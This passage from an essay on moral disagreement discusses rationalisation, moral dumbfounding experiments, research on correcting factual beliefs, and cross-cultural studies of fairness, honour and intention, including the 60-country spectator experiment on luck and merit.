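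Smyth thinks *human* works in the same way. This matters because a popular explanation of racism is that racists falsely believe their victims are less than human. His example is Peter the Venerable, a twelfth-century French abbot, who told the Jews, "Truly I doubt whether a Jew can be really human". This is false as a claim about biology, but Peter was addressing Jews themselves and reproaching them for refusing to believe the truth, which makes little sense if he thought they lacked the minds to understand him. He doubted their humanity because they denied that Jesus was the Son of God. They did deny it, so the only nonmoral belief that Smyth finds at work here is true. He concludes that Peter and a modern reader disagree about the moral standing of people who reject a religious claim.

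Smyth seems right about the word but too quick to conclude that no false belief was involved. Peter also believed that Jesus was divine, which an atheist would call a mistake about what exists. A defender of the error view could therefore say that Peter's error was theological rather than biological. But many Christians today share Peter's belief about Jesus and regard Jews as their moral equals. The belief isn't enough to produce contempt, so the defender has to find a further factual mistake that Peter made and these Christians don't.

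The philosopher David Livingstone Smith, whom Smyth cites, connects the idea of the subhuman with the Great Chain of Being, a traditional ranking that put human beings just below the angels and above every other creature. Calling people subhuman places them below humans in this ranking. Facts about their anatomy or intelligence would not refute that placement unless the speaker had based it on those traits.

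This argument applies to only some of the beliefs that people cite in moral disputes. The belief that executions deter murder contains no hidden moral judgement, and a person can hold it and still oppose every execution. Smyth needs his other argument for beliefs like this one.

### Reasons found after the verdict

Suppose a man says that cockroaches are awful and that people ought to exterminate them. Asked why, he says that they spread disease. His argument is valid if we add the premise that people ought to exterminate whatever spreads disease. Smyth doubts that the man's view came from this argument. The man probably finds cockroaches disgusting, and would probably still want them dead if someone showed him good evidence that they were clean. He may not believe the added premise, and may have relied on it only because he expected his listener to accept it.

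Smyth makes the same point about the death penalty. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, had suggested that people might disagree about whether it is justified because they disagree about whether it deters crime. Smyth asks readers whether they would change sides if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. He expects few would, because support for executions comes in large part from a desire for retribution, and opposition probably comes in large part from compassion. He cites research on Americans' attitudes as evidence.

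His question is a good one, but people can answer "no" to it for different reasons. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty gives the just punishment of a murderer a value of 5, subtracts 3 for the risk of executing an innocent person, and adds 1 for each murder he expects an execution to prevent. If he expects an execution to prevent two murders, his total is 5 − 3 + 2 = 4. If he then learns that it prevents none, the total drops to 2 and he still supports the death penalty. Deterrence supplied half his original total, so he was not rationalising. If he had subtracted 6 for the risk to the innocent, the same correction would have taken his total from 1 to −1, and he would have changed sides.

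If someone keeps a moral judgement after losing a reason for it, the judgement may never have depended on that reason, or it may have had other support. Smyth allows that someone who believed a single execution would end all violent crime might be swayed by that belief, though neither side of the death penalty debate holds it. This suggests that many people give deterrence some weight, but that realistic estimates of its effect are too small to decide the matter for them.

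Smyth draws on Nietzsche, who accused moral philosophers of inventing arguments for what they already wished to be true, and on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Smyth does not claim that every moral judgement arises in this way. He points out that a judgement can be correct even if the reasons people give for it are rationalisations, because the feeling behind it may respond to something that really matters. For example, a woman who recoils from torture and gives a bad argument against it may still be right that torture is wrong.

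### Aristotle on slavery

Aristotle thought that some forms of slavery were just. In a passage that Smyth quotes, the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood traces this view to the nonmoral belief that non-Greeks were so much less intelligent than Greeks that slavery was in their own interest. Investigation has since refuted that belief. If Wedgwood is right, a modern reader can share Aristotle's moral principles and reject only his belief about non-Greeks.

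Smyth objects that Wedgwood gives no evidence that this belief produced the moral judgement. The belief is also only partly nonmoral. A Greek could have found out by talking to foreigners how well they could reason. But whether someone who plans badly is better off as another person's property depends on how much freedom is worth, and people who disagree about slavery are likely to disagree about that too.

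The principle that Aristotle and his modern readers supposedly share is also doubtful. As Smyth reconstructs it, more intelligent beings should control the lives of those who are not intelligent enough to secure their own well-being. Most people accept something like this for small children and adults with severe dementia, but they expect a guardian to act for the good of the person in his care and would be appalled if he sold her or lived off her work. A modern reader who came to share Aristotle's opinion of foreigners would have a reason to appoint guardians for them, but not to buy them as slaves. To justify slavery, Aristotle also needed the view that less able people may serve as tools for others, which no intelligence test could refute.

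Aristotle's *Politics* contains evidence for both readings. He accepted that some captives were slaves by law but not by nature, which suggests that he took his own criterion seriously. But he also knew that some of his contemporaries thought slavery contrary to nature. Later in the work he recommends offering slaves their freedom as a reward, which seems inconsistent with his claim that natural slaves are better off enslaved. This is consistent with his defending a practice he already accepted, but it doesn't prove that he was.

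Some relativists face the same problem as realists. They hold that a person's moral judgement is true relative to the values the person would have without factual errors, so they can deny that a slaveholder's approval of slavery was true even for him. Smyth points out that they are also assuming that the approval came from a factual error.

### How many disputes the facts could settle

Smyth uses some simple arithmetic to illustrate how far rationalisation could limit error explanations. Haidt and his colleague Fredrik Björklund claim that intuition explains the great majority of moral judgements. Smyth supposes that the figure is 75%. He stipulates this number, which he considers conservative, and does not take it from any measurement. He also assumes that the two sides of a dispute are independent, so that knowing how one person reached a verdict tells us nothing about how the other did.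 Then

P(both sides rely on intuition) = 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 56%

P(neither side does) = 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 6%

P(only one side does) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 38%

Smyth infers that error explanations would fail in about 56% of disputes and definitely succeed in only about 6%. He says in a footnote that an error explanation can sometimes account for the mixed disputes.

Mixed disputes are six times as common as disputes in which neither side relies on intuition. Correcting the facts can end a mixed dispute only if the person who relies on facts has them wrong. If that is so in half of mixed disputes, correction would end another 19% of all disputes, bringing the total to 25%.

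The assumption of independence is also questionable. Some subjects, such as incest, provoke a strong reaction in almost everyone. Others, such as how to distribute a scarce vaccine, lead many people to ask about the facts. If the two sides always reached their verdicts in the same way, there would be no mixed disputes at all. The results also depend heavily on the figure that Smyth stipulates:

| Judgements that rest on intuition | How the two sides are related | Both rely on intuition | Only one does | Neither does |
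|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Independent | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 75% | Independent | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 75% | Always alike | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 90% | Independent | 81% | 18% | 1% |

More seriously, the calculation assumes that facts cannot change an intuitive judgement. A woman who sees a stranger cutting open a child feels horror without any reasoning, but the horror fades when she learns that the stranger is a surgeon. Her intuition depended on a factual belief. Facts may also fail to end a dispute in which nobody relies on intuition, as with Ann and Carl. The calculation is a good reason not to assume that most disputes are like Ben's, but we can't use it to work out how many are.

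### Judgements without reasons

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) opens with the best-known evidence for Smyth's view of reasons, a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college. They are on holiday together and decide to have sex. They use two forms of contraception and enjoy it, but decide not to do it again. They keep it secret, which makes them feel closer.

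Most people say immediately that this was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention the dangers of inbreeding, then remember that the couple used contraception, or they predict emotional damage although the story says there was none. Many end up saying that they can't explain why but just know it is wrong. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding, which means stubbornly holding on to a moral judgement, with some puzzlement, despite having no reasons to support it. Haidt concluded that intuition usually produces the judgement, and that people then argue for it as a lawyer argues for a client. He presented this as a plausible but unproven alternative to the view that reasoning produces moral judgements.

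In the original experiment, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy interviewed only 31 students at the University of Virginia. They published the results in *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), a departmental report at Lund University in Sweden. At first, 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was all right. After an interviewer had argued against the others' reasons, 32% said so. Most of the students kept their view, but the arguments apparently changed about one condemning verdict in seven.

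Butterfill's *Moral Dumbfounding* describes a later study in which Haidt and Björklund reported that giving people an extra mental task made them more dumbfounded but did not change their judgements. If people had reached their judgements by careful reasoning, one might expect the extra task to affect them as well as the explanations.

The students might have had a good reason that the interviewer had disallowed. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable they found the story, on a scale from 0 to 100. The claim that the couple would keep their secret received an average of 83, but the claim that the relationship would not suffer received only 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the couple or those close to them received 20. Many students seem to have been judging an act they thought harmful,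 even though the author had described it as harmless.

In a second experiment, Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 students much as the original researchers had done. Of these, 21 condemned the act, and nobody who heard the counterargument changed their verdict. After the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, most of them withdrew reasons they had given earlier. At some point, 15 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet none of the 21 came to believe that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if the story were true.

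In a third experiment, the researchers looked for students who had no reason to condemn the act because they believed the story was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Of 53 students, 14 met both conditions, and four of those had condemned the act. After interviews, only one of the four still condemned it without resolving the contradiction. Students' beliefs about whether the relationship would suffer also predicted their verdicts better than their disgust did. Haidt, by contrast, had reported that for similar stories, such as one about a family that eats its dead dog, people's feelings predicted their verdicts better than their claims about harm did.

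A person can accept a reason that played no part in their decision. In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues give the example of a man called Pat, who has already decided not to go swimming because getting changed and dried is too much trouble. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will have filled the beach, Pat says, "Yeah exactly!"

McHugh and colleagues therefore counted a reason as the basis for a verdict only if people had both accepted it and mentioned it themselves. They gave the story to 110 people, and 20 said that the act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason. When they excluded everyone who accepted either the claim about harm or the claim about norms, as Royzman and colleagues had, none of the remaining 14 was dumbfounded. When they excluded only those who had both accepted and mentioned the reason, 52 people remained and 8 of them,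 or 15%, were dumbfounded. Of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with the act, 12 accepted at least one of the claims that supposedly explained why others condemned it.

These experiments suggest that moral dumbfounding is real but much less common than the original interviews implied. They don't settle the more important question of whether the students condemned the act because they expected it to damage the relationship, or expected the damage because they had already condemned the act. Royzman and colleagues concede that the second is possible. In their third experiment, students gave their verdicts four weeks before they answered questions about harm, so the verdicts could have influenced the answers.

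### When the verdict changes the belief

In 1991 Elliot Turiel, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb found that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, and that people who thought it begins later generally did not. They took this to show that factual assumptions shape moral judgements. Haidt replied that the finding was only a correlation, and that a gut feeling against abortion might just as well lead someone to believe that life begins at conception.

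Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, found evidence that moral judgements can shape factual beliefs. They studied invented dilemmas about doing something terrible to save several lives, and real disputes such as that over the death penalty. The more immoral people considered an act to be in itself, the less good they expected it to do. This is odd, because whether an act is wrong in itself and whether it works are separate questions. One would expect many people to consider executions barbaric but effective, or deserved but useless.

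That finding was a correlation too, so Liu and Ditto also had people read an essay arguing that the death penalty was either moral or immoral in itself. The essays did not discuss its effects, but reading them changed what people believed about its costs and benefits. Because the researchers varied only the moral argument, this is better evidence about the direction of influence than a survey could provide.

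People have a motive to make such adjustments. Someone who thinks executions are wrong but save innocent lives faces a painful tradeoff, which he can avoid by deciding that executions save nobody. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, argue that people often deal with moral conflict in this way, and that this makes political conflict worse because groups with different values come to hold different factual beliefs. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What is right is right*, call part of the process "factualization", in which people construct factual-looking justifications for a moral evaluation.

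People also judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. Murdock, writing for the University of California's news service, reports Ditto's account of an experiment that Stanford researchers published in 1979. They gave people studies on whether the death penalty deters crime, with the same methods but different conclusions. People thought the studies were better when they supported their own side. Ditto says that liberals and conservatives both do this. Some of it may be reasonable, since a person who has good evidence for a belief should look harder at a study that contradicts it. It becomes rationalisation when the belief itself came from the person's moral judgement.

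If verdicts shape beliefs in this way, many surveys will make error explanations look more successful than they are. Suppose every opponent of the death penalty says that it fails to deter crime and every supporter says that it succeeds. People's beliefs would match their verdicts perfectly, even if nobody had reached a verdict by thinking about deterrence. To find out whether the belief affects the verdict, researchers have to change the belief and see whether the verdict changes too.

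### Changing the facts

In 1991 Wainryb asked young people about acts such as a father spanking his son. People who disapprove of spanking often believe it teaches a child nothing, and people who approve often believe it works. She asked participants to suppose that the facts were the opposite of what they believed, and they generally changed their judgements to match. This answers part of Haidt's objection, because if people had invented their beliefs merely to defend their judgements, supposing the opposite should not have changed those judgements.

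Wainryb's participants only had to imagine different facts, however. A man may sincerely say that spanking would be acceptable if it helped children, knowing that he will never have to believe that it does. If someone showed him a study finding that it does, he might attack the study. Experiments like Wainryb's show whether people accept in principle that the facts matter, but to find out whether people would give up a moral judgement, a researcher has to correct a factual belief they actually hold.

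*How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), by Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva, reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen Americans accurate information about income inequality and taxes. The information made them considerably more concerned about inequality, but it only slightly changed their views on most taxes and on aid to the poor. The exception was the estate tax. Support for it doubled when people learned how few Americans' estates ever pay it.

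Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin found an even smaller effect in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019). Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In seven experiments over eleven years, the researchers told people the correct number. People lowered their estimates, but their attitudes to immigration barely changed.

Smyth's account predicts results like these. If people overestimate immigration because they dislike it, correcting the figure will not change their dislike. But other explanations are possible. A person may oppose immigration because he expects it to lower wages, and learning that there are fewer immigrants than he thought would not tell him how they affect wages. The experiments may therefore have corrected a belief that people's verdicts did not depend on.

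Kuziemko and her colleagues found a similar complication. They attributed part of the small effect on policy views to people's low trust in government. Someone who becomes worried about inequality may still oppose a tax if he expects the government to waste the money, and that expectation is another factual belief. To see how much of his opposition would remain, researchers would have to correct that belief too, if it is false, and any other false beliefs he relies on. The estate tax may have been different. Many people seem to have opposed it because they thought it fell on ordinary families, and to have had little else against it once they learned that it didn't.

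Small effects in correction experiments are therefore weak evidence of rationalisation, although the large effect on the estate tax is fairly strong evidence that some political judgements depend on false beliefs. Researchers could learn more by first asking people which facts would change their minds, then showing them good evidence of those facts. People like the first Ben would change their verdicts, while people like the second would keep theirs and offer new reasons.

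### If rationalisation is itself a mistake

Defenders of a shared core can reply that rationalisation was always one of the errors they proposed to correct. If people defend their verdicts with reasons that did not produce them, they are confused about why they hold those verdicts, and clearing up the confusion might bring them closer to agreement. Simon Fitzpatrick made a similar suggestion in 2014. People absorb their society's norms without noticing and seldom examine them, so he thought that disagreements between cultures might end if both sides compared their gut reactions with their other beliefs.

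Smyth replies that nobody has shown that reflection would have this effect, and that a mere possibility can't restore confidence in a belief once there is evidence that it came from an unreliable source. If a red lamp is shining on a wall, a person can't defend her belief that the wall is red by saying that people might also see it as red in daylight. He also argues that the remedy would discredit too much. Realists acquired their own opposition to slavery largely from their upbringing, and if a belief needs a history of careful reflection to be justified, theirs may not be justified either.

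These answers are stronger against a claim to moral knowledge than against the idea of a shared core. A defender of the core needs people to hold the same values once they stop rationalising, but she needn't show that anyone's present opposition to slavery is justified. Smyth's first answer still applies to her, because she too predicts something that nobody has tested properly.

Two women interviewed in Royzman and colleagues' third experiment had condemned Julie and Mark, although both accepted that the act was harmless and that only harm makes such acts wrong. When an interviewer pointed out the contradiction, one woman withdrew her condemnation. The other kept it and gave up the principle that only harm matters. Both corrected the same inconsistency, and they ended up further apart than they had started. Two people prove very little, but their responses show that consistency alone need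 not produce agreement.

People also might not always regard rationalisation as a mistake. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning*, Cusimano reports that people treat moral considerations as legitimate grounds for a belief that the evidence doesn't support. They may think, for example, that someone should believe in a friend's innocence out of loyalty. A person who thinks this can know that her own belief rests on loyalty and still be unwilling to give it up. Correcting her would mean overruling the value she places on loyalty, so the correction would no longer be neutral between different people's values.

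When people give up a rationalisation, the feeling behind it usually remains, and the harder question is whether they would still endorse it. The man who hates cockroaches might learn that they are harmless and decide that disgust alone is a poor reason to kill them. A supporter of the death penalty might stop talking about deterrence and find that he wants murderers to suffer for what they did, whether or not it saves anyone. If his opponent feels some of the same desire but gives it less weight, they share a value and rank it differently. If she knows everything he knows and still feels no such desire, their argument about deterrence hid a difference in their terminal values. Rationalisations conceal a shared core only if nearly everyone would find some of the same values underneath and still endorse them without the false reasons.

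## Whether disagreement survives when everyone has the same facts

Correcting people's beliefs one at a time is slow, and a researcher can never be sure of having found every mistaken one. Researchers can instead invent a small situation, tell everyone the same facts about it and compare their verdicts. A Norwegian and an Indian may know very different things about poverty, but both can be told only that two strangers did a job and that a lottery gave one of them all the pay. If they still disagree about whether to share out the money, the reason can't be that one knows more about the strangers than the other.

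### A choice about two strangers' pay

The economists Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen, Erik Sørensen and Bertil Tungodden ran the largest experiment of this kind, with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published their paper, *Fairness Across the World*, in September 2026. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) described the design in an early presentation.

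The researchers hired workers through an online labour market and put them in pairs. After the job, one worker in each pair would receive $6 and the other nothing unless a third person, the spectator, changed the split. The spectators were a representative sample of at least 1,000 people in each country, interviewed by the polling company Gallup in 2018. A spectator could leave the split at $6 and $0, change it to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3, with the amounts adjusted to local prices. Spectators had no money of their own at stake, but their choices determined what real people earned.

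The researchers randomly assigned each spectator one of three versions of the story. In the luck version, a lottery had picked the worker who got the $6. In the merit version, the $6 had gone to the worker who did the job better. In the cost version, a lottery had again picked the winner, but the other worker received only $1 for every $2 the spectator took from the winner, so an equal split left them with $2 each.

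Each person hears a randomly chosen version, so the groups within a country should be alike on average. If Kenyans who hear the merit version share less than Kenyans who hear the luck version, the source of the inequality must explain the difference. A Kenyan and a Canadian who both hear the luck version are responding to the same story.

The researchers scored each choice by dividing the gap between the two workers' pay by their total pay, so the three options score 1, 0.5 and 0. For two people, this score equals the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of a country's income inequality.

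### Three views of fair pay

The team distinguishes three views of what is fair when nobody has broken the rules. An *egalitarian* thinks inequality is unfair whether it comes from luck or performance. A *meritocrat* accepts inequality that comes from performance but not from luck. A *libertarian* accepts both.

Each spectator made only one choice, and one choice doesn't reveal which view a person holds. Someone who leaves the better worker with all $6 could be a meritocrat or a libertarian. But the luck and merit versions together give the share of each view in a whole country, by a method that Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Attitudes to inequality*:

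egalitarians = share who divide equally in the merit version

libertarians = share who accept inequality in the luck version

meritocrats = share who accept inequality in the merit version − share who accept it in the luck version

If 80% of spectators in a hypothetical country accept an inequality that comes from performance and 30% accept one that comes from luck, then 20% are egalitarians, 30% are libertarians and 50% (80 − 30) are meritocrats.

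The subtraction assumes that anyone who accepts an inequality due to luck would also accept one due to performance. It also assumes that people took in the story. If a quarter of the spectators in the invented country had ignored it and picked an option at random, their choices would have been split the same way in both versions, and the estimated share of meritocrats would have dropped from 50% to about 38%. A country could therefore look less meritocratic than it is because the interviews went badly there.

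The team's model of a spectator also separates what a person thinks is fair from how much they care about fairness:

V(y) = −β(y − m)² − (cy)²

Here V is how good the spectator considers an outcome, y is the amount that goes to the worker who would otherwise get nothing, and m is the amount the spectator thinks that worker ought to get. The cost of moving money is c, and β is the weight the spectator gives to fairness compared with avoiding waste. When moving money is free (c = 0), the best choice is y = m, so even a spectator who cares only slightly about fairness will choose what they think is fair.

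When half the money is lost in the transfer, c is 1 and the best choice becomes y = mβ/(β + 1). A spectator who thinks $2 would be fair will ideally transfer enough for the worker to get $1.50 if β is 3, but only $1 if β is 1. Two such spectators agree about what is fair but give fairness different weight, much as Ann and Carl gave different weight to the displaced families. A libertarian and a meritocrat who hear the luck version disagree about m, and so about what fairness requires.

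### Where people accept luck

Across all the countries, people chose 0.26 more inequality on average in the merit version than in the luck version. Adding a cost to redistribution raised inequality by only 0.05. Personal characteristics made even less difference. Women chose about 0.01 less inequality than men, and education had no clear effect.

Countries differed much more, and Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in the working-paper version of *Fairness Across the World*, attribute most of that variation to disagreement over whether inequality caused by luck is fair. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the published study, reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing what someone had gained by chance.

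Almås and colleagues ranked the 60 countries in results they presented in 2020. In this selection, rank 1 is the country where spectators chose the least inequality, or where merit made the least difference.

| Country | Inequality in the luck version | Inequality in the merit version | Difference that merit made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 57 |
| Canada | 2 | 42 | 60 |
| Egypt | 5 | 23 | 54 |
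| United States | 28 | 57 | 50 |
| Germany | 37 | 29 | 28 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 | 3 |
| Czechia | 54 | 54 | 23 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 1 |
| Vietnam | 59 | 60 | 15 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 2 |

Small differences in rank mean little, because a typical country had about 330 spectators for each version and its average could easily be off by 0.05. The extremes are more informative. Canadians chose very little inequality when a lottery had picked the winner and a good deal when performance had, as meritocrats would. The source of the inequality mattered much less to people in China, who left most of it in place either way. It also mattered little to people in Bangladesh, but they chose less inequality than people in any other country when one worker had performed better.

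Almås and colleagues found that the share of meritocrats rises with a country's income per person (the correlation is 0.62) and is small in China, India and many poorer countries. They suggest that meritocracy may be a Western ideal rather than a global one. The ranking of countries by how much inequality from luck people tolerated fits this only loosely. Egypt and Jordan were among the five countries least tolerant of such inequality, while Germany was more tolerant than most and Czechia ranked next to Pakistan.

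### What people believe about the rich

Gallup also asked the spectators about inequality in their own countries. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eight were about possible reasons why the rich are richer than the poor, such as hard work, luck, crime, innate ability and family opportunities. The ninth was that the rich will work and invest less if the government raises their taxes.

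On average, people believed that luck contributes more to inequality than merit does, and they disagreed more about what redistribution costs. People in richer countries were more likely to blame background factors such as luck and family, and less likely to expect higher taxes to discourage work. People in many countries also blamed selfishness, a belief that was strongest in India and Pakistan and weakest in the United States and Canada, according to Stockholm University's *Strong Belief that the Rich are Rich due to Selfishness*.

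Almås and colleagues found no correlation between these beliefs and the choices people made about the two workers. If spectators had treated the workers as stand-ins for the rich and poor at home, those who think the rich earned their money should have left the winner with more money. If people had made up beliefs about the rich to defend their ideas of fairness, libertarians should have been especially likely to say that the rich work hard. Neither seems to have happened on a large scale, although a single choice and a few short questions are crude measures of people's ideas of fairness and their beliefs about the rich.

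In *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, Harrs and Sterba (2025) use experimental games and surveys from the United States and five European countries to explain how people's views of fairness combine with their beliefs about whether merit determines income. Each predicted whether people wanted their government to reduce inequality. The beliefs strongly predicted which policies meritocrats supported, but predicted other people's choices less well. This is to be expected, because a meritocrat who learns that most fortunes are inherited has a reason to support a tax on them, and a libertarian doesn't. This difference may also help explain why accurate information about inequality has so little effect on people's views about most taxes, since many recipients don't think the source of a fortune matters.

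### Americans, Norwegians and business students

The worldwide study grew out of Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden's 2020 comparison of the United States and Norway, two rich countries with very different welfare states. Americans accepted significantly more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations. When the inequality came from merit rather than luck, the level that spectators chose rose by about 0.20 in the United States and 0.15 in Norway. A high cost of redistribution hardly affected their choices in either country.

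The United States and Norway had similar shares of meritocrats, which is surprising because people often describe the United States as a meritocracy and Norway as egalitarian. The United States had many more libertarians and far fewer egalitarians than Norway. Many of the Americans who left all the money with the better worker would also have left it with the winner of a coin toss, so their choices in the merit version alone don't show that Americans care more about rewarding good work.

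People within one country can also differ in this way. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) gave similar choices to 271 business students at Cornell University during a compulsory class. The students chose an inequality of 0.43 when luck had decided the outcome and 0.62 when performance had, compared with about 0.36 and 0.56 for Americans in general. These gaps are between a quarter and a third as large as those between Americans and Scandinavians.

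The students differed from other Americans mostly in how they responded to waste. When moving a dollar destroyed half of it, they chose an inequality 0.20 higher than when moving money was free. In representative American samples, the effect is close to zero. Everyone knew how much money would disappear, so a disagreement about economics can't explain the difference. The students seem to have given more weight to the total amount the two workers received. The third view predicts this kind of difference in weights, although it could also reflect what business schools teach.

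Since each student judged all three situations, Preuss and colleagues could classify individuals. Of the students, 10% were egalitarians, 23% libertarians and 23% meritocrats. The other 44% fitted none of these views. Many of them took more from a lucky winner than from a better worker but still let the lucky winner keep more than half. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, likewise found that most people take positions between the extremes, and that raising the stakes did not significantly change their answers. So spectators don't disagree just because they treat $6 as too little to think about.

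Bechert and Osberg (2026), in *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, question whether we can learn much about a country's values from its average, since beliefs about fair pay differ within countries as well as between them. The average inequality would be 0.5 if half the people in a country left all the money with a lottery winner and half divided it equally, but it would also be 0.5 if everybody chose the same split of $4.50 and $1.50.

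### Insults in the American South

Psychologists studying honour have looked for the same kind of disagreement over violence. In *Culture of Honor* (1996), Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that white men in the American South are readier than northerners to answer an insult with force. People from herding regions of Scotland and Ireland had settled much of the South, bringing the herder's concern for a reputation for toughness. In surveys, southerners were not much more likely than northerners to approve of violence in general, but they were more likely to approve of it when a man used it to protect himself or answer an insult.

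Cohen, Nisbett and their colleagues tested this on male students at the University of Michigan. As a student walked down a corridor, an accomplice bumped into him and called him an "asshole". Other students made the same walk without incident. The researchers measured cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress, before and after. It rose by 79% in insulted southerners and by 42% in other southerners. In northerners it rose by 33% after an insult and by 39% without one. In a further experiment, a large man then walked straight towards the student in a narrow corridor. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was about nine feet away, while insulted southerners waited until he was about three feet away. Northerners stepped aside at about six feet in either case.

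Cohen and Nisbett also ran an experiment on moral judgements, which is more relevant here than measurements of hormones and footsteps. They sent letters to employers around the country from an invented job applicant who admitted to a crime. In one letter he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and then challenged him to a fight. In the other he had stolen cars because he needed money. They received 112 replies. Southern employers answered the killer more sympathetically than northern employers did, but the two groups treated the thief alike.

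In *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), John Doris and Alexandra Plakias used this work against realists such as Richard Boyd, who expect agreement on the facts to end most moral disagreement. They considered the usual ways of explaining a disagreement away and thought none fitted. Both groups of employers had read the same letter. Southerners no longer profit from a reputation for toughness, so self-interest doesn't explain their sympathy, and nothing suggests that they reason worse than northerners. Doris and Plakias concluded that many northerners and southerners probably disagree fundamentally about when violence is permissible.

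This argument has gaps. An employer can feel sorry for a killer and still think he did wrong. Northerners and southerners may also disagree about what an insult does. Insulted southerners in the Michigan experiments were more likely to think that a witness would consider them less manly. If they were right, the insult harmed them more than it harmed a northerner, and both groups could accept that a man may defend himself against serious harm. Otherwise, they were making a factual error. To rule this out, a researcher would have to ask northerners whether they still condemn a man who fights when he really would lose his neighbours' respect by not fighting.

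Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser (2010) also doubted that the research on honour could settle the question. They thought a better candidate was a study of a rural Mayan community in Mexico. Most people in industrial countries treat harming someone by an action as worse than harming them by failing to act, but members of this community did not. That distinction is harder to trace to a belief about consequences, since the harm is the same in both cases.

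### Accidents and intentions

The distinction between deliberate and accidental harm seems equally basic. The anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) tested how much intent matters in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of foragers, herders or small farmers, such as the Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia. The other two were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. People heard short stories, including one about a man who takes someone else's bag at a market, either knowing whose it is or mistaking it for his own. Other stories were about hitting someone, poisoning a water supply and eating forbidden food.

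People in every society studied took intentions into account to some degree, but how much intentions mattered varied widely. They mattered most in Los Angeles, while on Yasawa, an island in Fiji, people judged some accidents about as severely as deliberate acts. Societies also differed over excuses, such as whether acting on a mistaken belief reduces blame. Barrett and his colleagues suggested that the heavy emphasis on intention in industrial societies may be a fairly recent cultural development rather than an inherent part of human moral judgement.

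This might be partly because many people on Yasawa believe that nobody can really know what is in another person's mind, and that it is improper to guess. An islander might therefore give little weight to a narrator's report that the man thought the bag was his. In an experiment by Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019), islanders normally judged accidents that did harm more severely than failed attempts to do harm. But when the researchers first had them think about people's thoughts, they judged the failed attempts more severely. The islanders apparently did care about intentions, and what they had in mind when they answered affected how much weight they gave them.

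This makes it hard to regard the original difference as one of fixed ends, but it doesn't make the difference an error. The story included both the act and the thought, and no fact determines which of them a judge should focus on. People may also have had different questions in mind. A neighbour who accidentally burns down a family's house may be blameless but still owe them a house, and a society that relies on families to compensate one another may care more about what he owes than whether he is to blame.

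### Whether the situations were the same

Even when a researcher gives everyone in an experiment the same description of a situation, participants still have to interpret the words, as Duncker and Asch would have expected. Michele Moody-Adams's objection that acts have local meanings may therefore apply to experiments too.

"Luck" is the most troublesome of these words. Tungodden pointed out in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that people in some cultures believe everything has a meaning and luck does not exist. A spectator who believes that fate or God chose the winner of the lottery does not think the $6 went to a random person. This spectator may share the meritocrat's view that people should get what they deserve and disagree only about whether the winner deserved it. Their disagreement would then come from a factual error, at least if the meritocrat is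 right about lotteries.

Religious ideas about fate probably can't explain the whole pattern. If they led people to accept luck, acceptance should be high in Egypt and Jordan, where most people are devout, and low in Czechia, one of the least religious countries in the world. Instead, acceptance is higher in Czechia than in Egypt or Jordan. The explanation could still be right for India, or for some people everywhere, and the team plans to study the role of religion.

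Spectators who were asked whether to take money from one stranger and give it to another may also have been judging their own right to interfere, as well as the pay. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2023), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, proposed that people in China care about merit but are reluctant to make an active choice. They had elite university students in China and France decide two workers' actual pay, and varied the starting split. The Chinese students left the split unchanged more often than the French students did, whatever it was.

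A libertarian who respects any starting point would also leave it unchanged, so the result alone doesn't show whether people acted from conviction or were reluctant to intervene. Belguise and colleagues rely partly on who left it unchanged. The tendency was strongest among Chinese students from working-class and farming families, and absent among those whose families had closer ties to private business. One might expect the opposite if libertarian convictions were the cause. The researchers attribute the tendency to a low sense of political agency, meaning that people who are not used to having a say over such matters leave them as they are.

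A different survey fits their suspicion. According to Science Norway, about 20% of Chinese adults in that survey counted as libertarians, meaning they think the government should not redistribute income at all. That is a larger share than in the United States, but far smaller than the majority in China who opposed redistributing a gain from luck in the worldwide study. Apparently, many Chinese people who wouldn't personally take money from a lottery winner don't object to the government redistributing income through taxes.

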